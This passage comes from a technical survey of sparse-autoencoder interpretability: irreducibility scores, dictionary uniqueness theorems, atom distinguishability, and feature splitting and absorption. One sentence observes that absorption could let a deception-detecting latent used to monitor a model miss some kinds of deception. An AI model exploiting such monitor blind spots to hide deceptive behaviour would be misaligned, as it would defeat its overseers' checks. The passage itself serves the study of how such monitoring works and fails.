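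Real activations are noisy and rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced the conditions with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b)

An index of 0 means that some rotation makes the parts independent. A higher index means that the parts carry information about each other under every rotation.

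The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three:

M(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] )

The hyperplane is v · f + c = 0, and the maximum is over all v and c. The square root is the typical (root mean square) distance of the points from the hyperplane, in the same units as v · f + c. With ε = 0.1, the band extends a tenth of that distance on each side. If most points lie in such a band, one part of the feature is usually close to zero, as in a mixture. An irreducible feature should therefore have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

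### Categories, a circle and a cloud

Three simple shapes show how the scores work. The first is a set of seven equally common, unrelated categories, each with its own axis. The categories sit at (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The hyperplane where the first coordinate is zero contains every category except the first, so the mixture index is 6/7, or about 0.86. A hyperplane through all seven points does not count, because their typical distance from it would be zero and the band would have no width.

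If seven equally common days sit at the corners of a regular heptagon, a straight line can pass through at most two of them, and a band with ε = 0.1 is too thin to include a third. The mixture index is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29. The separability index is high because the two coordinates share 1.95 bits of information even at the best rotation, where one axis runs from the centre through a corner. The circle is irreducible by both scores.

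A Gaussian cloud, in which every coordinate follows a bell curve, has an even lower mixture index, about 0.08, because only 8% of a bell curve lies within a tenth of a standard deviation of its centre. But it is fully separable. Suppose two coordinates have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, which gives them a mutual information of 0.74 bits. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, to line up with the cloud's longest and shortest directions, makes the coordinates independent, so the separability index is 0. A low mixture index alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is irreducible.

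If a cloud of data points is Gaussian and perfectly round, it is reducible, because every rotation of the axes gives independent parts. But nothing in the data favors one pair of parts over another. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this is why independent component analysis, a classical method for recovering independent sources from mixed signals, has to assume that at most one source is Gaussian.

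### Ranking 1,000 clusters

Engels and colleagues applied both scores to their 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 latents. For each cluster, they projected the rebuilt activation vectors onto the first and second principal components, then the second and third, and so on up to the fourth and fifth. They calculated both scores in each plane and averaged each score across the planes. To estimate mutual information, they tried 1,000 angles and counted how many points fell into each cell of a 40-by-40 grid.

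They ranked the clusters by (1 − M) × S. The circle of days came 9th, the circle of years 15th and the circle of months 28th. If the ranking had been random, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 would have been about 1 in 50,000. The scores clearly respond to something these circles have and most clusters lack. But the researchers had already found the circles by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores can pick out circles and is weaker evidence that they are reliable for other shapes.

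Eight clusters ranked above the days, but a high rank does not establish what a cluster represents. In plots of the top clusters, the points grouped clearly by the current token. The paper discusses only two of these clusters in any detail, one for the token "such" and one for "B". In both, the points also seemed to group by the next token, separately from the grouping by current token. Engels and colleagues tentatively suggest that this could be a sign of belief states, in which a model uses several dimensions to represent the probabilities of what may follow. Other researchers had found such states in small transformers trained on artificial data.

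Engels and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B by eye. They found only the days and months to be both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

### What the scores depend on

The scores can change even if the network does not, because they depend on which inputs the researcher collects. Suppose Monday and Friday each account for 40% of the mentions of days of the week in a set of office emails, and the other five days for 4% each. The seven points do not move, but a line through Monday and Friday now contains 80% of the data. The mixture index rises from 0.29 to at least 0.8, which makes the circle look like a mixture.

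The separability index is just as sensitive to the choice of texts. If we divide a world map into four quarters, treat each quarter as one point, and use texts that mention all four equally often, the index is 0, because knowing whether a place is in the north doesn't help predict whether it is in the east. If we remove the texts about the south-western quarter, a southern place must be in the east, and the index rises to 0.25 bits. Engels and colleagues define features relative to the distribution of input text, so this follows from their definition. But anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about the network itself would have to check that the result holds across different collections of text.

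There is also no score at which a feature becomes irreducible. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the plane that shows the circle has a mixture index of 0.475 and a separability index of 0.95 bits, compared with 0.29 and 1.95 bits for a perfect heptagon. Noise, unequal frequencies and variation in the radius could contribute to the difference. Engels and colleagues regard the days as more likely to be irreducible than typical clusters, yet they describe an artificial shape with a mixture index of only 0.259 as probably a mixture. The mixture index also depends on the width of the band. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the index of a Gaussian cloud from about 0.08 to at least 0.38. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility.

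The way the two scores are combined also affects the ranking. In another scheme, the researchers sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each cluster by the minimum of its two positions. Days moved to 8th and years to 12th, but months fell from 28th to 105th. Someone who inspected only the top 100 clusters would have missed the month circle, even though the circle itself had not changed.

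Estimating mutual information from a grid of 1,600 cells adds another source of error. When there are few points, the coordinates will seem related by chance, which raises the estimate. Clusters that are rarely active can therefore look less separable than they are.

Using two-dimensional projections causes a more serious problem. The seven unrelated categories from the earlier example are equally common and equally far apart, so they vary by the same amount in every direction that separates them, and the choice of principal components is arbitrary. One possible choice is a plane in which the seven points form a regular heptagon. The mixture index is 2/7 in that plane but 6/7 in the full space. Real categories are rarely arranged so evenly, but a low score in two dimensions does not rule out a mixture in more dimensions.

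The visible calendar order of the days and months is better evidence against unrelated categories than their rank, although neither index uses it. Seven labels can go around a circle in 360 different ways, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Seven unrelated categories would therefore have a 1 in 360 chance of falling into calendar order, and twelve would have a chance of about 1 in 20 million. The order does not exclude overlapping atoms for neighbouring months.

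Finally, the definition misses compounds that lie along one direction. A one-dimensional feature has no second dimension to split off, so every individual latent counts as irreducible. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, this would include the "blue-square" direction, even though the network built it by adding blue to square. Such a direction has to be split another way, such as by writing it as a sum of directions from a second dictionary.

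### Latitude and longitude

Engels and colleagues included the separability condition to exclude features that often occur together but describe different things, such as latitude and longitude. Every place has both, so they are not a mixture, but Engels and colleagues regard the two as independent and therefore doubt that they belong to a single feature.

A network that calculates distances may need to use latitude and longitude together even if they are independent in the data. One degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator but about 56 km at 60 degrees north, so the effect of changing the longitude depends on the latitude. If one part of the network processed latitude and another processed longitude, adding their outputs would not give the right distance.

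Engels and colleagues considered a causal definition that would take this into account. It starts from a fixed set of prompts and a subspace of the activation vector. If the researcher replaces the contents of that subspace with those from another prompt, the model should give the other prompt's answer. The subspace is reducible if it divides into two orthogonal parts that each pass this test, and if running the rest of the model on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both together. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a specific set of prompts, so they would have had to choose a task before searching for features. Their main definition is purely statistical, which they list as a limitation.

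A small change in the task can change the causal answer. On a flat map, a place 3 km east and 4 km north of a station is 5 km away. Separate outputs of 3 and 4 would add up to 7, so the distance is not a sum of that kind. But the squared distance is a sum of one term per coordinate, 9 + 16 = 25, and squared distances are enough to tell which of two places is closer. A network that only had to choose the closer place could therefore process the coordinates separately.

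The causal definition can also group too much into one unit. A network that calculates the cost of an order has to multiply price by quantity, so the effect of each depends on the other, but few people would call them one unit. Whether the network also uses the parts separately matters more. If a network uses latitude to answer questions about climate and longitude to answer questions about time zones, it makes sense to count them as two units, even if it combines them to calculate distance.

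If a network only calculates distances on a flat map, the case for treating the plane as a single unit is much stronger. Distances stay the same when the axes rotate, so dividing the plane into north–south and east–west is no better than using any other pair of perpendicular axes. Statisticians have a comparable concept in independent subspace analysis, which looks for independent groups of signals that may each have several dimensions. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* explains that the method can identify the groups but not the axes within a group, because any rotation inside the group fits equally well.

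Even if researchers agree on which splits to allow, the smallest parts may not be unique. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024), which develops a method for separating effects that stay constant over time from those that change, gives an example in three dimensions. One split uses the three coordinate axes, and the other rotates the second axis and one of the others by 45 degrees. In both splits, the parts are uncorrelated and cannot be split further by the same criterion. Suppose an effect has strength 1 along the first axis, t along the second and 1 along the third, where t is time. The effect is constant in two parts of the first split but in only one part of the second.

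## When can there be only one correct decomposition?

Sparsity can identify directions when statistical independence does not. In a round Gaussian cloud, coordinates along any pair of perpendicular axes are independent, so independence can't pick out one pair. But if a network represents two features along perpendicular directions in a plane and only one is active at a time, the activation vectors form a cross. A dictionary with two directions that uses one per input must then contain the directions of the cross's two lines, because no other pair of lines passes through all the points.

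Uniqueness theorems extend this to larger dictionaries. If activation vectors are sparse sums of well-separated directions, and the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary reconstructs the vectors as sparsely. Proving this requires showing that two different sparse combinations of the directions never give the same vector, and that no other set of directions fits all the vectors as sparsely.

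### Two combinations with the same sum

Suppose a dictionary in the plane has three directions, east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and north-east (0.71, 0.71), and the sparsity level is K = 2. The vector (2, 1) is 2 times east plus 1 times north. It is also 1 times east plus 1.41 times north-east. The vector alone therefore doesn't determine which two directions are active.

Limiting the overlap between directions prevents such collisions. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. If

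μ < 1/(2K − 1)

then every vector has at most one combination of K or fewer directions. For K = 2 the limit is 1/3, and the dictionary above has a coherence of 0.71.

Suppose two different combinations of at most K directions give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2K directions that adds up to zero. Let h be its largest coefficient in absolute value. The other terms, of which there are at most 2K − 1, must cancel the term with coefficient h, but each contributes at most μ|h| along that term's direction. If (2K − 1)μ is less than 1, they cannot cancel it, so the two combinations must be the same.

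Large dictionaries can't meet this condition at the sparsity levels that researchers often use. For K = 50 the limit is 1/99, or about 0.010. But a space has only so much room for nearly perpendicular directions. The Welch bound, a standard result from signal design, gives the lowest coherence that m directions in d dimensions can have:

μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B, the lowest possible coherence is about 0.019. Even a dictionary that achieved this minimum would satisfy the condition only up to K = 26. Random directions would have a coherence of about 0.12, because coherence depends on the most closely aligned of 134 million pairs. They would satisfy the condition only up to K = 4.

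A dictionary can fail the condition without having any collisions. Uniqueness requires only that no two different combinations of at most K directions give the same vector, which is called the spark condition. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary satisfies it if the space has at least 2K dimensions. With 2,304 dimensions, randomly chosen directions would satisfy it for K up to 1,152.

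However, the spark condition only excludes exact collisions. Two directions one degree apart satisfy it for K = 1, but a little noise would make them impossible to tell apart. A more useful condition requires different combinations to give clearly different vectors. Checking every combination is infeasible, because with 16,384 directions and K = 50 there are about 10²⁶³ sets of 100 directions to examine. Even deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

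*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proposes checking only the combinations of latents that occur in the data. The test merges the sets of latents active on two inputs and checks whether the directions in the merged set are close enough to perpendicular. If the merged sets pass, the activations are nearly unique for those inputs, though not for every possible vector. This standard is more realistic than coherence because two similar directions cause no trouble if the network never uses them in ways that could be confused.

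Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the same vectors equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. A researcher who finds the correct dictionary may therefore still be wrong about when each latent is active.

### Recovering the dictionary from the data

Finding the dictionary is harder because both the directions and the activations are unknown. Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published a uniqueness result for this problem in 2006, and Hillar and Sommer (2011) developed the theory further in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* These results assume that the dictionary satisfies the spark condition and that the data contain sufficiently varied combinations of its directions. Any dictionary of the same size that fits the data at the same sparsity level must then match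 the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions.

The coloured shapes from earlier show why variety matters. The dictionary of combinations worked because every blue square gave the same vector. Suppose instead that blue, red, square and circle have perpendicular directions and strengths that vary independently. The blue squares then spread out over a plane. No finite number of lines can cover a plane, so a dictionary of combinations would need more and more directions as examples accumulate.

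Intersecting these planes then gives the individual directions. The blue squares lie in one plane and the blue circles in another, and the two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for blue. Most proofs of uniqueness rely on some version of this step.

Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data, with an error in the recovered directions that grows in proportion to the noise. They also calculated a number of examples that is always enough for a suitably designed data set:

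N = m(k − 1)C(m, k) + m

Here m is the dictionary size, k is the sparsity level, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of m. The formula gives 28 examples for four directions used two at a time, and about 10¹⁵² for 16,384 directions used 50 at a time. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but nobody can rely on this guarantee for a language model.

The theorem also requires a limit on the size of the rival dictionary. Without one, a rival could simply list the data by giving each example its own direction. It would then reconstruct every example perfectly with a single active direction, which is as sparse as possible.

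### Rivals of a different size

Nobody knows the correct dictionary size for a real network, so a theorem about rivals of equal size is of limited use. Peng and colleagues prove a broader one. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, so every activation vector is a sum of at most K atoms from a dictionary of M, where each atom has length 1 and is multiplied by a nonnegative strength. They also assume that the atoms are well separated, meaning that if the strengths in two combinations differ by some amount, the resulting vectors differ by at least a fixed fraction γ of that amount. Random directions meet this requirement with high probability if the space has enough dimensions, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the dictionary size. The requirement therefore avoids the problem that the Welch bound causes for coherence.

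The theorem also requires richness. For every possible set of K atoms, there must be inputs that activate atoms from that set, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For the coloured shapes, every pair must occur, including blue with red, and the strengths in each pair must vary too much to fit on a finite number of lines through the origin.

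Peng and colleagues call the sparsity level the description length, because it is the largest number of directions needed to describe any input. If the postulate and richness hold, their Theorem 1 restricts which other dictionaries can reconstruct every vector exactly:

| Rival's size | Rival's description length | Can it be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| M | K | Only if it is the same dictionary in a different order |
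| Any | Less than K | No |
| Less than M | Less than 2K | No |
| Less than M | 2K or more | Not excluded |
| More than M | K or more | Not excluded |

Removing a single atom from the dictionary therefore at least doubles the description length of some input.

The proof begins with the argument about planes. Given richness, the rival dictionary must describe each K-dimensional space of atoms with a single set of its own directions, because finitely many smaller subspaces can't cover the whole space. The rival therefore needs at least K directions per input. If the two dictionaries have equal size and description length, their K-dimensional spaces match one to one, and intersecting these spaces isolates each atom.

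To rule out a smaller rival, the proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to reproduce it. Any set of up to 2K atoms must be linked to at least as many directions as it has atoms, since otherwise the atoms would not be independent. If the rival's description length is below 2K, any K atoms also share fewer than 2K linked directions. Peng and colleagues show that, given these two facts, every atom can be paired with a different rival direction. The rival would then have at least M directions, which contradicts the assumption that it is smaller.

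For almost every choice of atomic directions, a smaller dictionary is much more costly than this. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the rival has more directions than the space has dimensions, its description length K′ must satisfy

K′ ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M

where M′ is its size. In the 3,072 dimensions of gemini-embedding-2, a dictionary with 10% fewer directions would need at least 309 of them for some input. The reason is that a smaller dictionary has fewer adjustable numbers, and it can make up for this only by using more directions to reproduce each atom.

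The researchers proved restricted versions of the theorems, and AI then proved the final versions. There are computer-checked proofs in Lean. The mathematics is sound, but every result depends on the postulate. The theorems do not prove that a real network has atoms, and Peng and colleagues point out that a sceptic could treat such a strong conclusion as a reason to doubt the postulate.

Richness is also an idealisation. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, so it produces only finitely many activation vectors. These always lie on finitely many lines, so no such model can be rich in the exact sense when K is 2 or more. This could be a technicality, because Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem needs only finitely many examples once the rival's size has a limit. Requiring every set of K atoms to occur is a more serious problem, because some features exclude each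 other, and a feature such as "dog" always comes with "animal".

Theorem 1 also rules out alternative dictionaries only if they reconstruct every vector exactly. In experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B left about 15% of the variance unexplained. Two different dictionaries with errors of that size do not contradict the theorem.

### When the dictionary is too small

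Peng and colleagues address this gap with a second theorem, the recovery principle. It applies to dictionaries that have fewer directions than there are atoms and are trained to approximate the vectors from a particular collection of inputs. The dictionary must use the correct sparsity level, and its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible. For any two atoms, each must also be active without the other on some of the inputs.

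Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how closely the learned direction must match the atom, but not on m or M. In other words, the dictionary first recovers the atoms that are common compared with everything it is too small to include.

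The main difficulty in the proof is that the learned dictionary could approximate the space spanned by one set of atoms with many different combinations, each covering a small part. Because well-separated directions force nearby vectors to have similar activations, the dictionary must use a single combination in some region. The space spanned by that combination nearly coincides with the space spanned by the atoms, and intersecting several such spaces again isolates individual atoms.

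The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover twice as many. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i, as is roughly true of words in a language, the theorem guarantees almost nothing until the dictionary is nearly as large as the full set of atoms. In simulations, autoencoders recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

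A separate version of the theorem covers atoms that always come with a broader one, as "dog" comes with "animal", but in this case the directions are not unique. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), and a text activates them at strengths 1 and 2, giving (1, 2). Another dictionary could replace "dog" with (−0.5, 1) and raise the strength of "animal" to 2, which also gives (1, 2). If "dog" never appears without "animal", this substitution works for every input. Each unit is active on the same texts in both dictionaries, so the data determine when it is active but not its exact direction.

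The recovery principle lets us test the postulate without knowing the true atoms, because common atoms should reappear in larger dictionaries and in dictionaries trained on different data.

### A score for distinguishability

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use the coherence condition to evaluate units directly. They call a unit an atom if its dictionary can reconstruct the activation vectors and no other sparse combination gives the same vector. They measure reconstruction by explained variance, which they call fidelity. Their other measure, which they call stability, is a measure of distinguishability and is unrelated to retraining.

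Since real dictionaries fail the strict condition, the score measures how much of the dictionary meets it. Let K_q be the number of active units that a share q of the inputs do not exceed, and let μ_q be the overlap that a share q of all pairs of units do not exceed. The score is the largest q for which

μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1)

If every input activates exactly 50 units, the limit is 0.0101, and the score is the share of pairs that overlap by less than this limit.

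The uniqueness proof needs every pair of units to pass, and a single pair with identical directions can cause a collision. Even if most pairs pass, that does not guarantee uniqueness for most units. Hu and colleagues' best autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 latents and scored 99.8%, which still allows around 54 million pairs to exceed the limit.

Hu and colleagues measure overlap with their own inner product, because the usual angles depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Rotating the activation vectors leaves the angles alone, but other invertible matrices can change them, and the network still behaves as before if the next computation undoes the change. The matrix that leaves (1, 0) alone and moves (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns two perpendicular directions into directions 45 degrees apart. Their atomic inner product does not change under such transformations:

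⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dⱼ

Here D is the matrix whose columns are the dictionary's directions. The formula in effect stretches the space so that the directions spread evenly over all its dimensions.

The argument about coordinates is correct, but it gives no reason to favor this inner product over others. Whether two combinations collide doesn't depend on angles, because an invertible matrix neither creates nor removes collisions, so a researcher may use any inner product to establish uniqueness. The Welch bound applies to every inner product once the units have length 1, so no choice of inner product allows 16,384 units in 2,304 dimensions to meet the strict condition for K = 50.

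Hu and colleagues support their choice by measuring the angles between the activation vectors of 128 entities, such as people and places. The vectors shared a common direction, and the typical angle between them was not 90 degrees when measured the ordinary way, but it was close to 90 when measured with an inner product estimated from 100,000 other activation vectors. That result is largely automatic, because the calculation removes shared directions from almost any set of vectors.

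### How neurons and autoencoders scored

In an earlier paper, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, reported a fidelity of 100% and a distinguishability of 0.5% for neurons. Publicly available autoencoders scored 48.8% and 68.2%. The 2026 paper adds autoencoders that the researchers trained themselves. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on text from Wikipedia, averaged over six layers:

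| Autoencoder | Fidelity | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, about 16,000 latents | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Gemma Scope, about 65,000 latents | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK, K = 50 | 88.7% | 39.3% |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU is their own design. Each latent has a positive and a negative threshold, and is active when its value lies outside the range between them. BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The models included two image generators.

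The low score for neurons is weak evidence about whether neurons are distinguishable. Hu and colleagues represent each neuron by the direction it adds to the output of the MLP block, and count it as active whenever its value is not exactly zero. The activation functions in these models rarely give exactly zero, so thousands of neurons count as active at once. With 5,000 active, the limit is about 0.0001, and even random directions in 2,304 dimensions would score only 0.4%. The neurons' axes are perpendicular in their own layer, before the output matrix mixes them, so the same test would give a perfect score there. Arora and colleagues found that the choice between these two representations greatly affects the size of circuits.

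Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that autoencoders with thresholds can identify atoms. Its conditions are demanding. For example, if eight atoms are active with positive strengths, and atoms overlap by up to 0.05, the weakest active atom must be more than 75% as strong as the strongest. The proof also doesn't establish the full theorem. It shows that suitable thresholds activate the right atoms with the right signs, but not that the strengths are right. If two active atoms of strength 1 overlap by 0.1, the encoder gives both a strength of 1.1, so the reconstruction is not exact. The theorem also assigns the correct weights to the autoencoder, so it does not show that training would find them.

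### What random directions would score

The paper includes no random dictionary for comparison, but a calculation can supply one. The cosine similarities of random directions in d dimensions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 2,304 this is 1/48, and about 37% of pairs fall below the limit for K = 50. The TopK autoencoders scored only slightly higher than this:

| Model | Dimensions | K | TopK score on Wikipedia | Expected for random directions |
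|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 50 | 39.3% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 50 | 49.3% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 50 | 51.1% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 20 | 84.9% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 20 | 93.4% | 88% |

The atomic inner product helps explain this. Because it spreads the directions evenly, almost any large dictionary has the same average squared overlap, about 1/d, provided the units have similar lengths. Learned directions can then hardly score better than random ones, and most of the variation in scores comes from the number of active units. In 2,304 dimensions, random directions with eight units active on every input would score 99.9%. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder activates few latents at a time, which is weak evidence that its directions belong to the network.

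The published scores suggest that Hu and colleagues rescaled the units to length 1, as their proofs assume. Under the formula for the inner product, the average squared length is d/m, which is below 1 when there are more units than dimensions. It is 0.14 for 16,384 units in 2,304 dimensions and 0.035 for 65,536. Without rescaling, overlaps would shrink as the dictionary grew, and larger dictionaries would score better for that reason alone. But the two Gemma Scope dictionaries scored almost the same despite their different sizes, and the large TopK dictionary scored 39%, when it would have scored close to 100% without rescaling.

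A more serious problem is that the autoencoders had little training data for their number of latents. For the Wikipedia comparison, Hu and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 300,000 activation vectors from one layer, with more than 200,000 latents. For another experiment they used about 123,000 vectors per layer and between 143,000 and 147,000 latents. This is close to the trivial case of a dictionary with one direction per vector, which Garfinkle and Hillar exclude by limiting the dictionary's size. Such a dictionary would have perfect fidelity and perfect distinguishability, whatever the network had learned. Hu and colleagues describe no test on held-out vectors, which would show whether the latents also describe new inputs.

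The earlier paper found that autoencoders reached near-perfect scores only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. Hu and colleagues attribute this to larger datasets containing more atoms, but memorisation would produce the same pattern.

### Distinguishable units and meaning

Hu and colleagues argue that a unit can have a single meaning (monosemanticity) only if it is distinguishable, since otherwise it would be unclear which unit a vector contains. To test whether the two properties go together, they sampled ten latents from each autoencoder and up to ten activating examples for each latent. A language model found the largest group of examples that shared a specific meaning, and people checked its answers. For the image generators, people did the whole evaluation. If seven of ten examples were in the largest group, the latent's monosemanticity was 0.7.

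Distinguishability and monosemanticity had a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder design. The correlation was also positive within each of the eight model and dataset pairs, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93.

The distinguishability score describes a whole dictionary, so these correlations compare autoencoders and do not show that the more distinguishable latents within a dictionary are more meaningful. Sparsity alone could also produce the correlation, because an autoencoder that activates fewer latents per input gets a higher distinguishability score, and its latents are likely to respond to a narrower range of inputs. The monosemanticity score is also biased towards rare latents. A latent with only two activating examples scores at least 0.5, and one with a single example always scores 1. Comparing autoencoders with equal numbers of active latents and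 equally common latents would show whether any correlation remains.

Hu and colleagues also compared atoms with HowNet, a database in which experts describe words using about 2,500 basic units of meaning called sememes. For each of 2,135 sememes, they looked for the atom whose activating words best matched the words with that sememe. They scored each match with F1, which combines the share of the atom's words that have the sememe with the share of the sememe's words that activate the atom. The best single atoms averaged 0.31 to 0.35, depending on the model. Combinations of 54 to 62 atoms from different layers averaged 0.78 to 0.82.

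They conclude that atoms are fine-grained components that combine into human concepts. But the search makes a high score easy to reach. It starts from atoms that mostly activate on words with the right sememe, then repeatedly adds the atom that raises the F1 score most, up to 800 atoms. A dictionary with a separate latent for every word could therefore reproduce any small set of words perfectly. Some of the actual atoms clearly group words, since 49 of them covered all but two of the 1,076 entries for "district" and added only 36 others. Repeating the search for random sets of words of the same sizes would show how much of the match comes from the atoms' meanings and how much from the search.

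## What happens to a unit when the dictionary grows?

Because the right dictionary size is unknown, researchers train autoencoders of several sizes on the same activation vectors and check whether a latent from one dictionary reappears in a larger one. It may reappear almost unchanged, or it may be replaced by narrower latents, which is called feature splitting. In a third outcome, called absorption, the latent may keep its apparent meaning but stay inactive on some inputs that fit that meaning, because a narrower latent activates on them instead.

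### Splitting

The standard example of splitting, from Bricken and colleagues, is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent that was active throughout such strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. Their dictionary of 16,384 had many more latents for base64.

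The split between letters and digits matches a difference in the network's predictions. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one token of digits never directly follows another. The digit latent therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser version of that set. But as the dictionary grew, some latents split and others merged, so they did not form a simple tree.

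Other splits have no readable meaning. Shi and colleagues describe an autoencoder for GPT-2 small that, on sentences with two names, spread a two-valued property, the position of a name, over at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no evident theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. A property with two values does not have ten natural parts, so this split looks like a product of the autoencoder.

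### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied latents for the first letter of a word. One latent in a Gemma Scope autoencoder seemed to mean "starts with S", and it detected such words fairly well, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a different latent, for variants of "short", was active instead.

The network still had the information about the first letter. When the researchers switched off the "short" latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. After they removed the part of the "short" latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", switching it off no longer had a significant effect on the answer. The "short" latent had therefore been supplying the first letter as well as the word.

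A small calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" activates both at strength 1. With one latent for each, the strengths add up to 2. If the second latent's direction is instead the diagonal between the two, that latent can reconstruct the same vector alone, at strength 1.41, while the first stays off. The sparsity penalty is then lower for "short" and unchanged for other words beginning with S. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the dictionary hasn't grown. This works because the word "short" always starts with S.

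Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this dependence matters, using four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent was inactive whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent's direction combined both features. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features.

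"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Splitting can be harmless compared with absorption. The same study found separate latents for lower-case "l" and capital "L", and both are easy to describe and use. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent's label still looks right. Someone who uses a deception latent to monitor a model could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

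### Why sparsity rewards "blue square"

A sparsity penalty can also favour latents that combine independent features. In the coloured-shapes example from Leask and colleagues, activating one "blue square" latent incurs a smaller penalty than activating separate "blue" and "square" latents.

Using one latent for each complete combination of properties, instead of one for each value, lowers the total strength by more as the number of properties grows, but it also requires a larger dictionary. Suppose objects have three properties with ten possible values each, and each value has its own direction of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Separate latents take up 30 places in the dictionary, and their strengths add up to 3 on each input. Latents for complete combinations take up 1,000 places, which only a large dictionary has, but each input needs just one of them, at strength √3, or about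 1.73.

With an unlimited dictionary, this process has no natural end. If directions of length 1, each scaled by its strength, add up to a vector x, the strengths must total at least |x|, because a path is never shorter than the straight line between its ends. The total equals |x| only if every active latent points the same way as x. A penalty on total strength is therefore lowest when every possible direction of an activation vector has its own latent. Dorrell (2026) analyses this limit for dictionaries trained with such a penalty in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*.

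Dorrell also proves that, in an optimal dictionary of this kind, no latent is active only while another one is. Such a dictionary therefore can't contain both a latent for "animal" and a latent for "dog" that is active only when the "animal" latent is. This goes further than the proof by Chanin and colleagues, which, as Shi and colleagues point out, compares only one narrow family of autoencoders. Dorrell's results assume that the encoder finds the best possible strengths for every input, which real encoders may not do. But when Dorrell checked real autoencoders, they satisfied the conditions on their training dataset, and increasingly failed them on datasets less like it.

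Splitting is therefore poor evidence about the network. Even if a network represented "animal" and "dog" separately, this kind of dictionary would still break up the pair. So Dorrell argues that splitting does not show the broad feature is absent.

In a TopK autoencoder, the advantage of a "blue square" latent is instead that it frees one of the k active places for another feature. That advantage disappears if k is large enough for every feature of an input to have its own place, so the effect of a larger dictionary depends on k.

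### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller parts). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and repeated the completeness test on two Gemma Scope autoencoders.

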